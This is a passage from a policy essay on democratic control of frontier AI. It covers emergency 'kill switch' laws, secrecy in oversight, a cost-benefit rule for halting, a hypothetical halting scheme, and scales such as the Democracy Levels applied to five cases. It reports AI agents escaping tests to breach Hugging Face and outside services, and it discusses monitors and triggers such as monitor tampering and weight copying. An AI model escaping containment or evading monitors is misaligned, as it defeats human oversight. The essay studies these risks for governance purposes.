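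4. The developer has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.
5. The secretary reports to Congress, which doesn't get a vote.

The bill would also leave out some of the incidents that worry people most. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI might have argued that the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, didn't count. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the omission. The bill lists powers to stop a model from answering and to cut off its users, but doesn't mention halting training.

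British politicians have made similar proposals. In *Alex Sobel's amendment*, the Labour MP asks for regulations that could give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

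Most people can see when a flood or war has ended, but they can't see when the danger from a halted AI model has passed. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by making the end of an order depend on a condition. The American regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the repairs that each aircraft needed.

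When officials suspend an AI system, a time limit protects the company from an indefinite suspension, and a condition for restarting protects the public if the fault hasn't been fixed. An AI law probably needs both, although they conflict if the time limit expires before the condition is met. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains when a system may start again.

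### What secrecy lets outsiders check

Some of the evidence for a halt, such as how to bypass a safeguard or where a developer stores its model weights, would help an attacker. Legislatures have dealt with similar secrets by letting a few members see them on behalf of the rest. The US Senate and House, for example, have had permanent intelligence committees since the 1970s.

In the Senate committee's most thorough investigation, its staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of September 2001. The committee concluded, in a summary published in December 2014, that brutal methods were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about them. But President Obama had ended the programme almost six years earlier, so the committee could only establish what had gone wrong.

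The committees did worse with surveillance. Their members knew that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of most Americans, but secrecy rules kept them from telling voters. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the documents, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Some members also couldn't judge the secret programmes they knew about. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a surveillance programme that he wasn't allowed to discuss with his staff. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate it. A legislator reviewing an AI halt would be in the same position without technical staff who could see the evidence too.

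Members of the public could sometimes see secret information too. Jurors in American trials don't need a security clearance even when the evidence is classified, though judges often replace the most sensitive parts with a summary. A small panel chosen by lottery could work on similar terms. Its members could compare the official account with the logs, check whether an event the law lists as a trigger had occurred, and find out whether anyone had overruled a warning, but they couldn't repeat the tests. Full vetting would take months and might exclude people with debts or relatives abroad, so the panel would no longer resemble the population.

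AI companies have started offering to help overseers. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" can't review government systems that work at machine speed. The company plans to give oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products, and to test tools that let authorised officials trace how AI contributed to a government decision. The problem is real, and OpenAI would leave control of the evidence and findings to the institutions. But the findings would stay with authorised officials, and the offer covers governments' use of AI rather than decisions inside OpenAI. An overseer using a supplier's model to inspect that supplier's work would also need an independent way to check the results.

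Much of the record can be public without helping anyone misuse a model. A regulator can publish that it ordered a halt, along with the date, the legal basis, the kind of danger, the name of the official responsible and the condition for restarting. In June 2026 the Commerce Department could have done all this for Fable without describing the bypass. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let nobody hide the existence of an entry in their decision register, even for classified defence programmes.

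Other details need to stay secret only for a time. Google's security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and an AI regulator could set a similar deadline. Naming victims is more difficult, because a company may not want its customers to know that somebody broke in. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face also got into four services that remained unnamed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A regulator could immediately publish the number and type of victims, and tell each victim privately. It should probably never publish instructions for making a weapon.

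### Facts and acceptable risk

Even someone who can see all the evidence has to decide how much risk justifies a halt. Suppose a halt costs *C*, the incident would cause a loss *L* if the danger is real and training continues, and the probability that the danger is real is *p*. Continuing then costs *pL* on average, so halting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*L*

If the halt would cost $20 million and the loss would be $2 billion, it makes sense to stop whenever the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. But if the developer expected to pay only $100 million of the loss, in compensation and lost business, it would save money by continuing until the probability reached 20 percent. At 5 percent, the developer would carry on and everyone else would want it to stop, even though they agreed on every fact. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to the developer, however expert its staff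 are.

Under Christiano's division of labour, specialists would estimate *p* and the number of patient records at risk, while citizens or their representatives would decide how many stolen records are as bad as a month's delay to a new drug, which affects *L* and *C*. The formula also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $20 million. Many people would pay more than $20 million to avoid that chance, especially if the loss were in lives, and how cautious to be is a political choice.

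Nuclear regulators have tried to separate the question of how much risk is acceptable from the technical question of whether a plant meets that standard. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to its neighbours' existing risk of dying suddenly in an accident. Engineers then estimated whether a given plant met the goal. The commissioners were appointed rather than elected, but they stated how much risk they would accept, and Congress could have objected.

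The separation is less clear when nobody can measure the probability. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask in scientific terms but can't answer with science, such as the chance of a very rare reactor accident. For AI, the estimates are often personal judgments. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Evan Hubinger, who tests the alignment of Anthropic's models, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Other experts think it is negligible. Choosing which expert to believe is then partly a choice about risk. A legislature could make that choice openly by ordering a halt whenever, for example, two out of five independent experts put the danger above 1 percent.

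### An illustration: halting a training run

In one hypothetical scheme, a statute lists three events that justify halting a frontier training run: a model reaches an outside network without permission, tampers with a monitor, or copies its own weights. The scheme also places a public inspector inside each lab.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | An automatic monitor stops the affected job | 1 minute | The job also stops if the monitor fails |
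| Trigger | The developer's head of security or the inspector can halt the whole run; both must agree to dismiss the alarm | 1 hour after the alarm | The whole run halts |
| Confirm | Two officials at the regulator, with written reasons | 24 hours after the halt | The halt lapses |
| Appeal | A judge who can see the secret evidence | 5 days after the developer applies | The halt continues |
| Extend | A committee of legislators, by a majority that includes opposition members | Day 14, for up to 60 days | The halt lapses |
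| Extend again | The whole legislature, by 60 percent | Day 74, and every 60 days after that | The halt lapses |
| Review | An inspector general outside the regulator, in a public report | 90 days after the halt ends | The committee does the review itself |

At 3.10 on a Saturday morning, an agent in training reaches an outside chatbot, much as one did at OpenAI in September. The monitor stops that job by 3.11. The inspector can't rule out that other agents have found the same route, so she halts the training run at 4.00. On Saturday evening the regulator's officials confirm the halt, because the logs show that 40 other agents had used the route. The developer doesn't appeal. On the ninth day it shows that two independent barriers now block the route, and the officials lift the halt. No legislator has voted, because elected politicians take over only when a halt lasts longer than two weeks.

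If nobody decides in the first hour, the run is halted, but later on a halt ends unless somebody decides to extend it. The first default is to halt because a mistaken halt does little harm in the first hour, and the danger may be growing. The default changes later because, after two weeks, the people who want to keep the run halted have had time to make their case. A legislature that feared accidents more than overreach could reverse the later defaults and keep the run halted until somebody voted to restart it.

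The developer would also have to save the weights and logs and keep the monitors running. A halted system can still cause harm if it is left in an unsafe state. Perez recounts how, in 2013, firefighters in Canada fighting a fire on a parked oil train shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Stopping a training run is fairly safe by comparison, but cutting off a model that hospitals rely on could hurt patients. A scheme for released models would therefore need backups and perhaps a gradual shutdown.

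### False alarms

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 jobs a day, one of them escapes, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand. The lab would get about 100 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm halted the whole training run for a day, the developer would never finish. In the illustration, an alarm stops only the flagged job, and two people have up to an hour to check it. A hundred one-hour checks would keep about a dozen pairs of reviewers busy for an eight-hour shift. If the monitor wrongly flagged one job in a hundred, the lab would need ten times as many reviewers, so regulators would have to test monitors for false alarms as well as missed escapes.

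Some people would raise the alarm without good reason. Perez cites a British train operator that recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. Britain fines people for this, and on modern trains an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. Penalties can also make honest people hesitate, and some hesitate even without them. In February 2026 a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. Such hesitation is a reason to let a machine raise the first alarm, and to protect any employee who raises one in good faith.

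### A government that abuses the power

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Trump administration would decide when to shut a model down, as The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out. The illustration would leave an administration less room to punish a company it dislikes, because officials would need an event on the statutory list, logs that a judge could read and, after two weeks, votes from the opposition.

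An official who wanted to keep a company stopped could still issue a new order each time the old one lapsed. The US government did something similar in 2010, after a judge blocked the six-month suspension of deepwater drilling it had imposed following the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The judge blocked the suspension because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew it and issued another with much the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this was not contempt of court. The statute should therefore forbid a second halt on the same facts unless a judge allows it.

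Two weeks is still long enough to do damage, especially just before a company sells shares. The safeguards also depend on companies being willing to appeal, and a company that hopes for government contracts may prefer to keep quiet.

Officials could also do the opposite and protect a favoured company by letting halts on its models lapse after 24 hours, which would be easier to miss. The statute could require them to publish their reasons for not confirming a halt, and let anyone whose systems the model had entered ask the judge to confirm the halt instead. The right to ask the judge would have helped Hugging Face, but not a victim who never learned which model was responsible.

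### A rival that does not stop

If one American lab halts for nine days, its competitors gain that time on it. The lab can survive this setback in a two-month cycle, unpleasant as it is, and it gets back a model it can control. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu predicts that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers from those that can't. Nobody has tested this yet, though hospitals and banks might well prefer a developer with that ability.

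At that pace, a 74-day halt would set a lab back by more than a whole model generation. If a Chinese lab kept working during the halt, some legislators would vote against an extension however dangerous the American model looked. Their objection would be reasonable if the danger came from highly capable models in general, because a Chinese model could cause the same harm. It would be much weaker if the fault lay in a particular training run, since a model that its developer can't control is no advantage to anybody.

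Long halts are therefore much easier to defend if other countries accept them too and let outsiders check that they comply. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an agreement under which states would ban training above a set amount of computing power. They would monitor chips for forbidden training, track where new chips go, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Governments would need to build much of this system before an emergency, because they can't locate and start monitoring a rival's chips within 74 days. Without the system, legislators voting on an extension would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies to know whether the rival had stopped.

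## Testing whether a decision met the standard

When a company or government says it made a decision democratically, voters need proof, because people use the word "democratic" for anything from an online survey to a binding referendum. Researchers have built several scales for comparing such claims.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels measure how much of the power over a decision has passed from someone who can now make it alone to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly. The decision might be what rules a lab sets on how far its chatbot may go in persuading users. Ovadya and colleagues took the idea partly from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine.

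| Level | What passes to the democratic process | Example: rules on persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informing the decision | A citizens' panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifying the decision | The panel writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
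| L3 | Making the decision | The panel's rules bind the company unless they prove illegal or technically impossible |
| L4 | Starting the process | A binding panel meets automatically whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Governing the process | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

The step from L1 to L2 may matter most, because at L2 the panel's rules take effect even if the company does nothing, whereas at L1 its recommendations have no effect unless the company acts. At L4 the company also can't choose when to ask. The hypothetical halting scheme comes close to L4 on day 14, when a halt ends unless legislators vote to continue it.

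One organisation can be at several levels at once. A lab might put its release decisions at L2 and the rules for its model's behaviour at L4. It might also accept binding decisions for a two-year trial.

A high level can do harm if the process is poor, since a company could bind itself to the verdict of a badly informed panel. The framework therefore adds 13 dimensions. Six concern the process: whether the participants represent the population, know the important facts and have time to deliberate, whether their decision is concrete enough to carry out, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow it. Three concern the company or agency that gives up power: whether it has committed itself, whether law or technology can hold it to that commitment, and whether it has made the process part of its normal work. The last four concern everyone else: whether people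 know about the process, whether they are willing and able to take part, whether they accept the result, and whether watchdogs have enough influence to notice and object if the company goes back on its word. An assessor records the findings on a "system card" and then names the highest level at which the process deserves trust.

By this method, Anthropic's 2023 exercise, in which members of the public wrote rules for a chatbot, arguably reached L1. Anthropic edited the rules before training a research model on them, and later used one of them to train a model it deployed. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for editing and rejecting rules, and L3 if it had promised to adopt the result. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for individual posts but L1 for policy. (Two of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Meta.) The level alone is a poor guide to how democratic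 something is, because the board has the second-highest level for individual posts even though no user elected it and, as the paper acknowledges, Meta didn't design it to be representative.

The paper applies the levels to regulators as well as labs. A regulator deciding whether AI agents can be legal persons could commission an assembly, and so could a lab deciding which safety thresholds a model must meet before release. The paper also lists questions for choosing a level. Negative effects on outsiders are a reason to aim for a higher level, and an emergency is a reason to aim for a lower one.

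Ovadya and colleagues don't want labs to wait for governments, because labs are closer to the facts and can act faster. They are probably right about speed, but a lab can usually take back power that it gave up voluntarily.

### Arnstein's ladder and the Right to AI

The best-known scale is much older and comes from American city planning. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) describes eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to educate or "cure" citizens without giving them any influence. The next three (informing, consultation and placation) are tokenism, because citizens may hear, speak or advise but officials keep "the continued right to decide". Citizens have real power only on the top three. They negotiate with officials in a partnership, hold most of the seats under delegated power, and run the programme themselves under citizen control.

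In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapted the ladder into four tiers of a "Right to AI". In the lowest tier, people are consumers who can use AI and perhaps fill in a survey. In the second, companies take some feedback, and in the third, governments set the rules. In the top tier, citizens have considerable authority, for example through assemblies and jointly owned data. Specialists could still handle technical details in fields such as aviation. OpenAI's 2026 proposals also used "Right to AI", but to mean affordable access, which on its own would leave people in the lowest tier.

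All three scales rank Anthropic's exercise low, but they are less helpful with a licensing agency that answers to an elected legislature. Arnstein's ladder would put most citizens near the bottom because the agency's officials hold the power, even though citizens can vote out the legislators. Mushkani and colleagues' tiers mix up who is in charge with how much say the public has. The agency would be in their third tier, but so would a dictatorship's agency, and both would rank above a company that gave its users a binding vote.

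Arnstein's rungs don't measure equality among the participants, and the tiers largely don't either. Arnstein counts a committee on which residents hold most of the seats as delegated power, even if a few prominent families picked all of those residents. Ovadya and colleagues do better, because their definition of a democratic process requires some equality among participants and one of their dimensions is representation, but neither affects the level a process is given. The scales include control of the agenda only near the top. An L3 panel can bind a company without any say over the question, and even at L4 the company has chosen the subject.

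### Seven questions

Dahl's five criteria cover equality and the agenda. Altman's sentence left four questions open. Two of them, which decisions are key and how much power the labs keep, add to Dahl's criteria. The other two, whose say counts and what "egalitarian" means, largely overlap with his criteria of inclusion and voting equality, so the combined test has seven questions.

1. Does the arrangement cover key decisions, such as training or releasing a frontier model? The statute or agreement should name them.
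2. Does it include the people who ought to have a say? The electoral roll, or the rules on who may join, will show who is missing.
3. Can those people make their views known before the decision? Good evidence would be a dated notice, a duty to reply to what they send in, and drafts that changed as a result.
4. Do they count equally when somebody decides? For a referendum the voting rules answer this, and for a board the rules on appointing and dismissing members do.
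5. Can they learn about the alternatives and the likely consequences? Look for published test results and a legal right to demand documents.
6. Can they choose the question and reopen it later? The rules should let outsiders propose and amend, and there should be an example of something they added.
7. Can they, or agents they control, overrule the company? A statute may give them the power to stop a model. A case in which a company changed course against its will is better evidence still.

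A record of changed decisions can be misleading, because a company that consults people only about matters it doesn't care about will change its mind often. It helps to check what the company gave up by making those changes.

Austin proposes a shorter standard, that governance should at least be representative, transparent and accountable. It is easier to remember, but it doesn't mention the agenda. She also cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and calls the administration's contrary position undemocratic. Agreement with polls is deliberately not one of the seven questions, because a lab can match public opinion by luck, and elected legislators can openly reject a popular idea and answer for it at the next election. Still, a wide gap between decisions and public opinion that lasts for years would be a good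 reason to check whether voters have any real control.

### Five cases

In the table, the first and last rows cover what the rules control, and the second to sixth cover how people can shape the rules. "Yes" means a law, rule or record establishes the point, and "partly" means the right is indirect or has a large gap. The marks are as of early December 2026.

| Question | White House Accord | Standards Authority (planned) | SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models | Engaged California |
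| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key decisions | Partly: training and deployment, but companies still decide | Partly: tests before release, for models not yet specified | Yes: release and internal use | Partly: sale in Europe, but perhaps not training or testing | Partly: AI's effects on work, but no particular decision |
| Inclusion | No: Trump and six companies agreed it | No: three labs are planning it | Partly: Californian voters only | Partly: EU voters only | Yes: any resident could discuss AI and work |
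| Participation | No: the meetings were private | Unknown: no comment procedure announced | Partly: public hearings, but companies can outspend others | Partly: open comments on the code, but extra workshops for developers | Partly: open to all, but only about 2,700 took part |
| Equality | No: only the signatories' consent counted | No: the labs' working group is considering leaders | Yes: equal votes for legislators and governor | Partly: votes for Parliament count for more in small countries | No: participants don't vote on what the state does |
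| Understanding | Partly: the text is public, but audits may not be | Unknown: no publication rules announced | Partly: companies publish safety reports, but write them themselves | Partly: the AI Office can demand evidence, but the public sees little of it | Partly: some participants joined small-group discussions |
| Agenda | No: the companies write the standards | No: the labs are choosing its tasks | Yes: legislators can amend it, and voters can propose laws | Partly: Parliament can amend laws, but generally only the Commission proposes them | No: the state chose the topic |
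| Power | No: only "morally binding" | No: no public body would supervise it | Partly: companies must keep their promises, but nobody can stop a release | Yes: the Commission can restrict or recall a model in Europe | No: officials can ignore the report |

Basu reports that Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution", but voters can't amend the Accord and no court can enforce it.

The marks for the Standards Authority are the least certain because its design is unfinished, and a cautious judge might refuse to score a plan at all. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the candidates for its leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. The Authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation.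 Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round, and some people in the industry fear that open-model developers would have little part in writing standards that might later apply to them. The labs could improve several marks by inviting public comment or accepting a public supervisor.

It makes more sense to start with the last row, which shows what power the public or its agents have, and then use the other rows to judge how democratic that power is, than to add up the marks. On this reading the EU rules come first, though they may not reach training or internal testing. Adding up the marks would put SB 53 first, although nobody can use it to stop a release. With two points for each "yes" and one for each "partly", SB 53 would get 10 out of 14, the EU rules 8, Engaged California 5, the Accord 2 and the Standards Authority 1.

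Reasonable people could dispute many of these marks. SB 53 does well on equality and the agenda because the table covers how California made the law and can change it. If it instead covered how a developer decides whether to release a particular model under SB 53, both marks would be "no", because the developer decides alone. The marks therefore support the claim that California's AI law is democratic, but not the claim that Californians control frontier AI.

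The answers in the inclusion row depend on how one resolves the boundary problem. Someone who thinks the members of an existing state should decide would give SB 53 and the EU rules a "yes". Someone who holds the all-affected principle might give both a "no", because the hospital patients in Kenya have no vote in either place. Anyone who accepts Kagan's defence of presidential control could also raise the Accord's answer to "partly", since Trump won a national election.

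Equality is debatable in the EU's case because of how Parliament allocates its seats. Malta has 6 for a little over half a million people, and Germany has 96 for about 84 million, so a Maltese resident has roughly nine times as much representation as a German one. This clearly departs from equal votes, but many Europeans accept it as protection for small countries.

The EU's "yes" for power can also be challenged. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a power to stop AI that somebody has used or tested, and the Commission has never recalled a model. Their standard would lower the mark to "partly". There may have been no recalls because developers fear the power enough to comply, but it is too early to tell.

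### Signs that a claim has failed

Some failures are visible without a full assessment.

| What went wrong | How it shows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company set the question | An obvious option is missing, and participants can't add it | In 2023 OpenAI wanted the public to set limits for AI but had already decided to build superintelligence |
| Officials could ignore the advice without giving reasons | Nobody has a duty to reply, and there is no list of rejected proposals | Engaged California's report will only "help guide" decisions |
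| The participants selected themselves | The organisers report how many took part, but not how they differ from the population | More than 400 responses came in when OpenAI invited emails about its industrial policy |
| Somebody had already decided | A vote, contract or approval has an earlier date than the consultation | Belgium's panel on AI finished after the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act |
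| The organiser picked the members | There are no published selection rules, or the organiser can replace anyone who objects | Each company chooses its own auditor under the Accord |

Arnstein described several of these problems in 1969 in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She called consultation on its own a "sham" because it "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". She also warned that people who get information late in the planning have little opportunity to influence the result. Mushkani and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real power. Taking part can also leave people worse off. After volunteers helped build translation tools for African languages, outsiders turned some of their work into commercial assets.

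These signs don't prove bad faith. A company may know a subject well enough to write a fair question, and self-selection misleads only when the organiser says the volunteers speak for the public. A duty to reply doesn't guarantee influence either, as the example of the imaginary country with the citizens' assembly shows.

Dates are usually the easiest thing to check. In the invented register entry, Helen Marsh approved the hospital model on 3 March for release on 17 March. If the developer had asked patients' groups for comments on 10 March, it could truthfully have said it consulted them before the release. But the register would show that Marsh had approved the release a week before the consultation.
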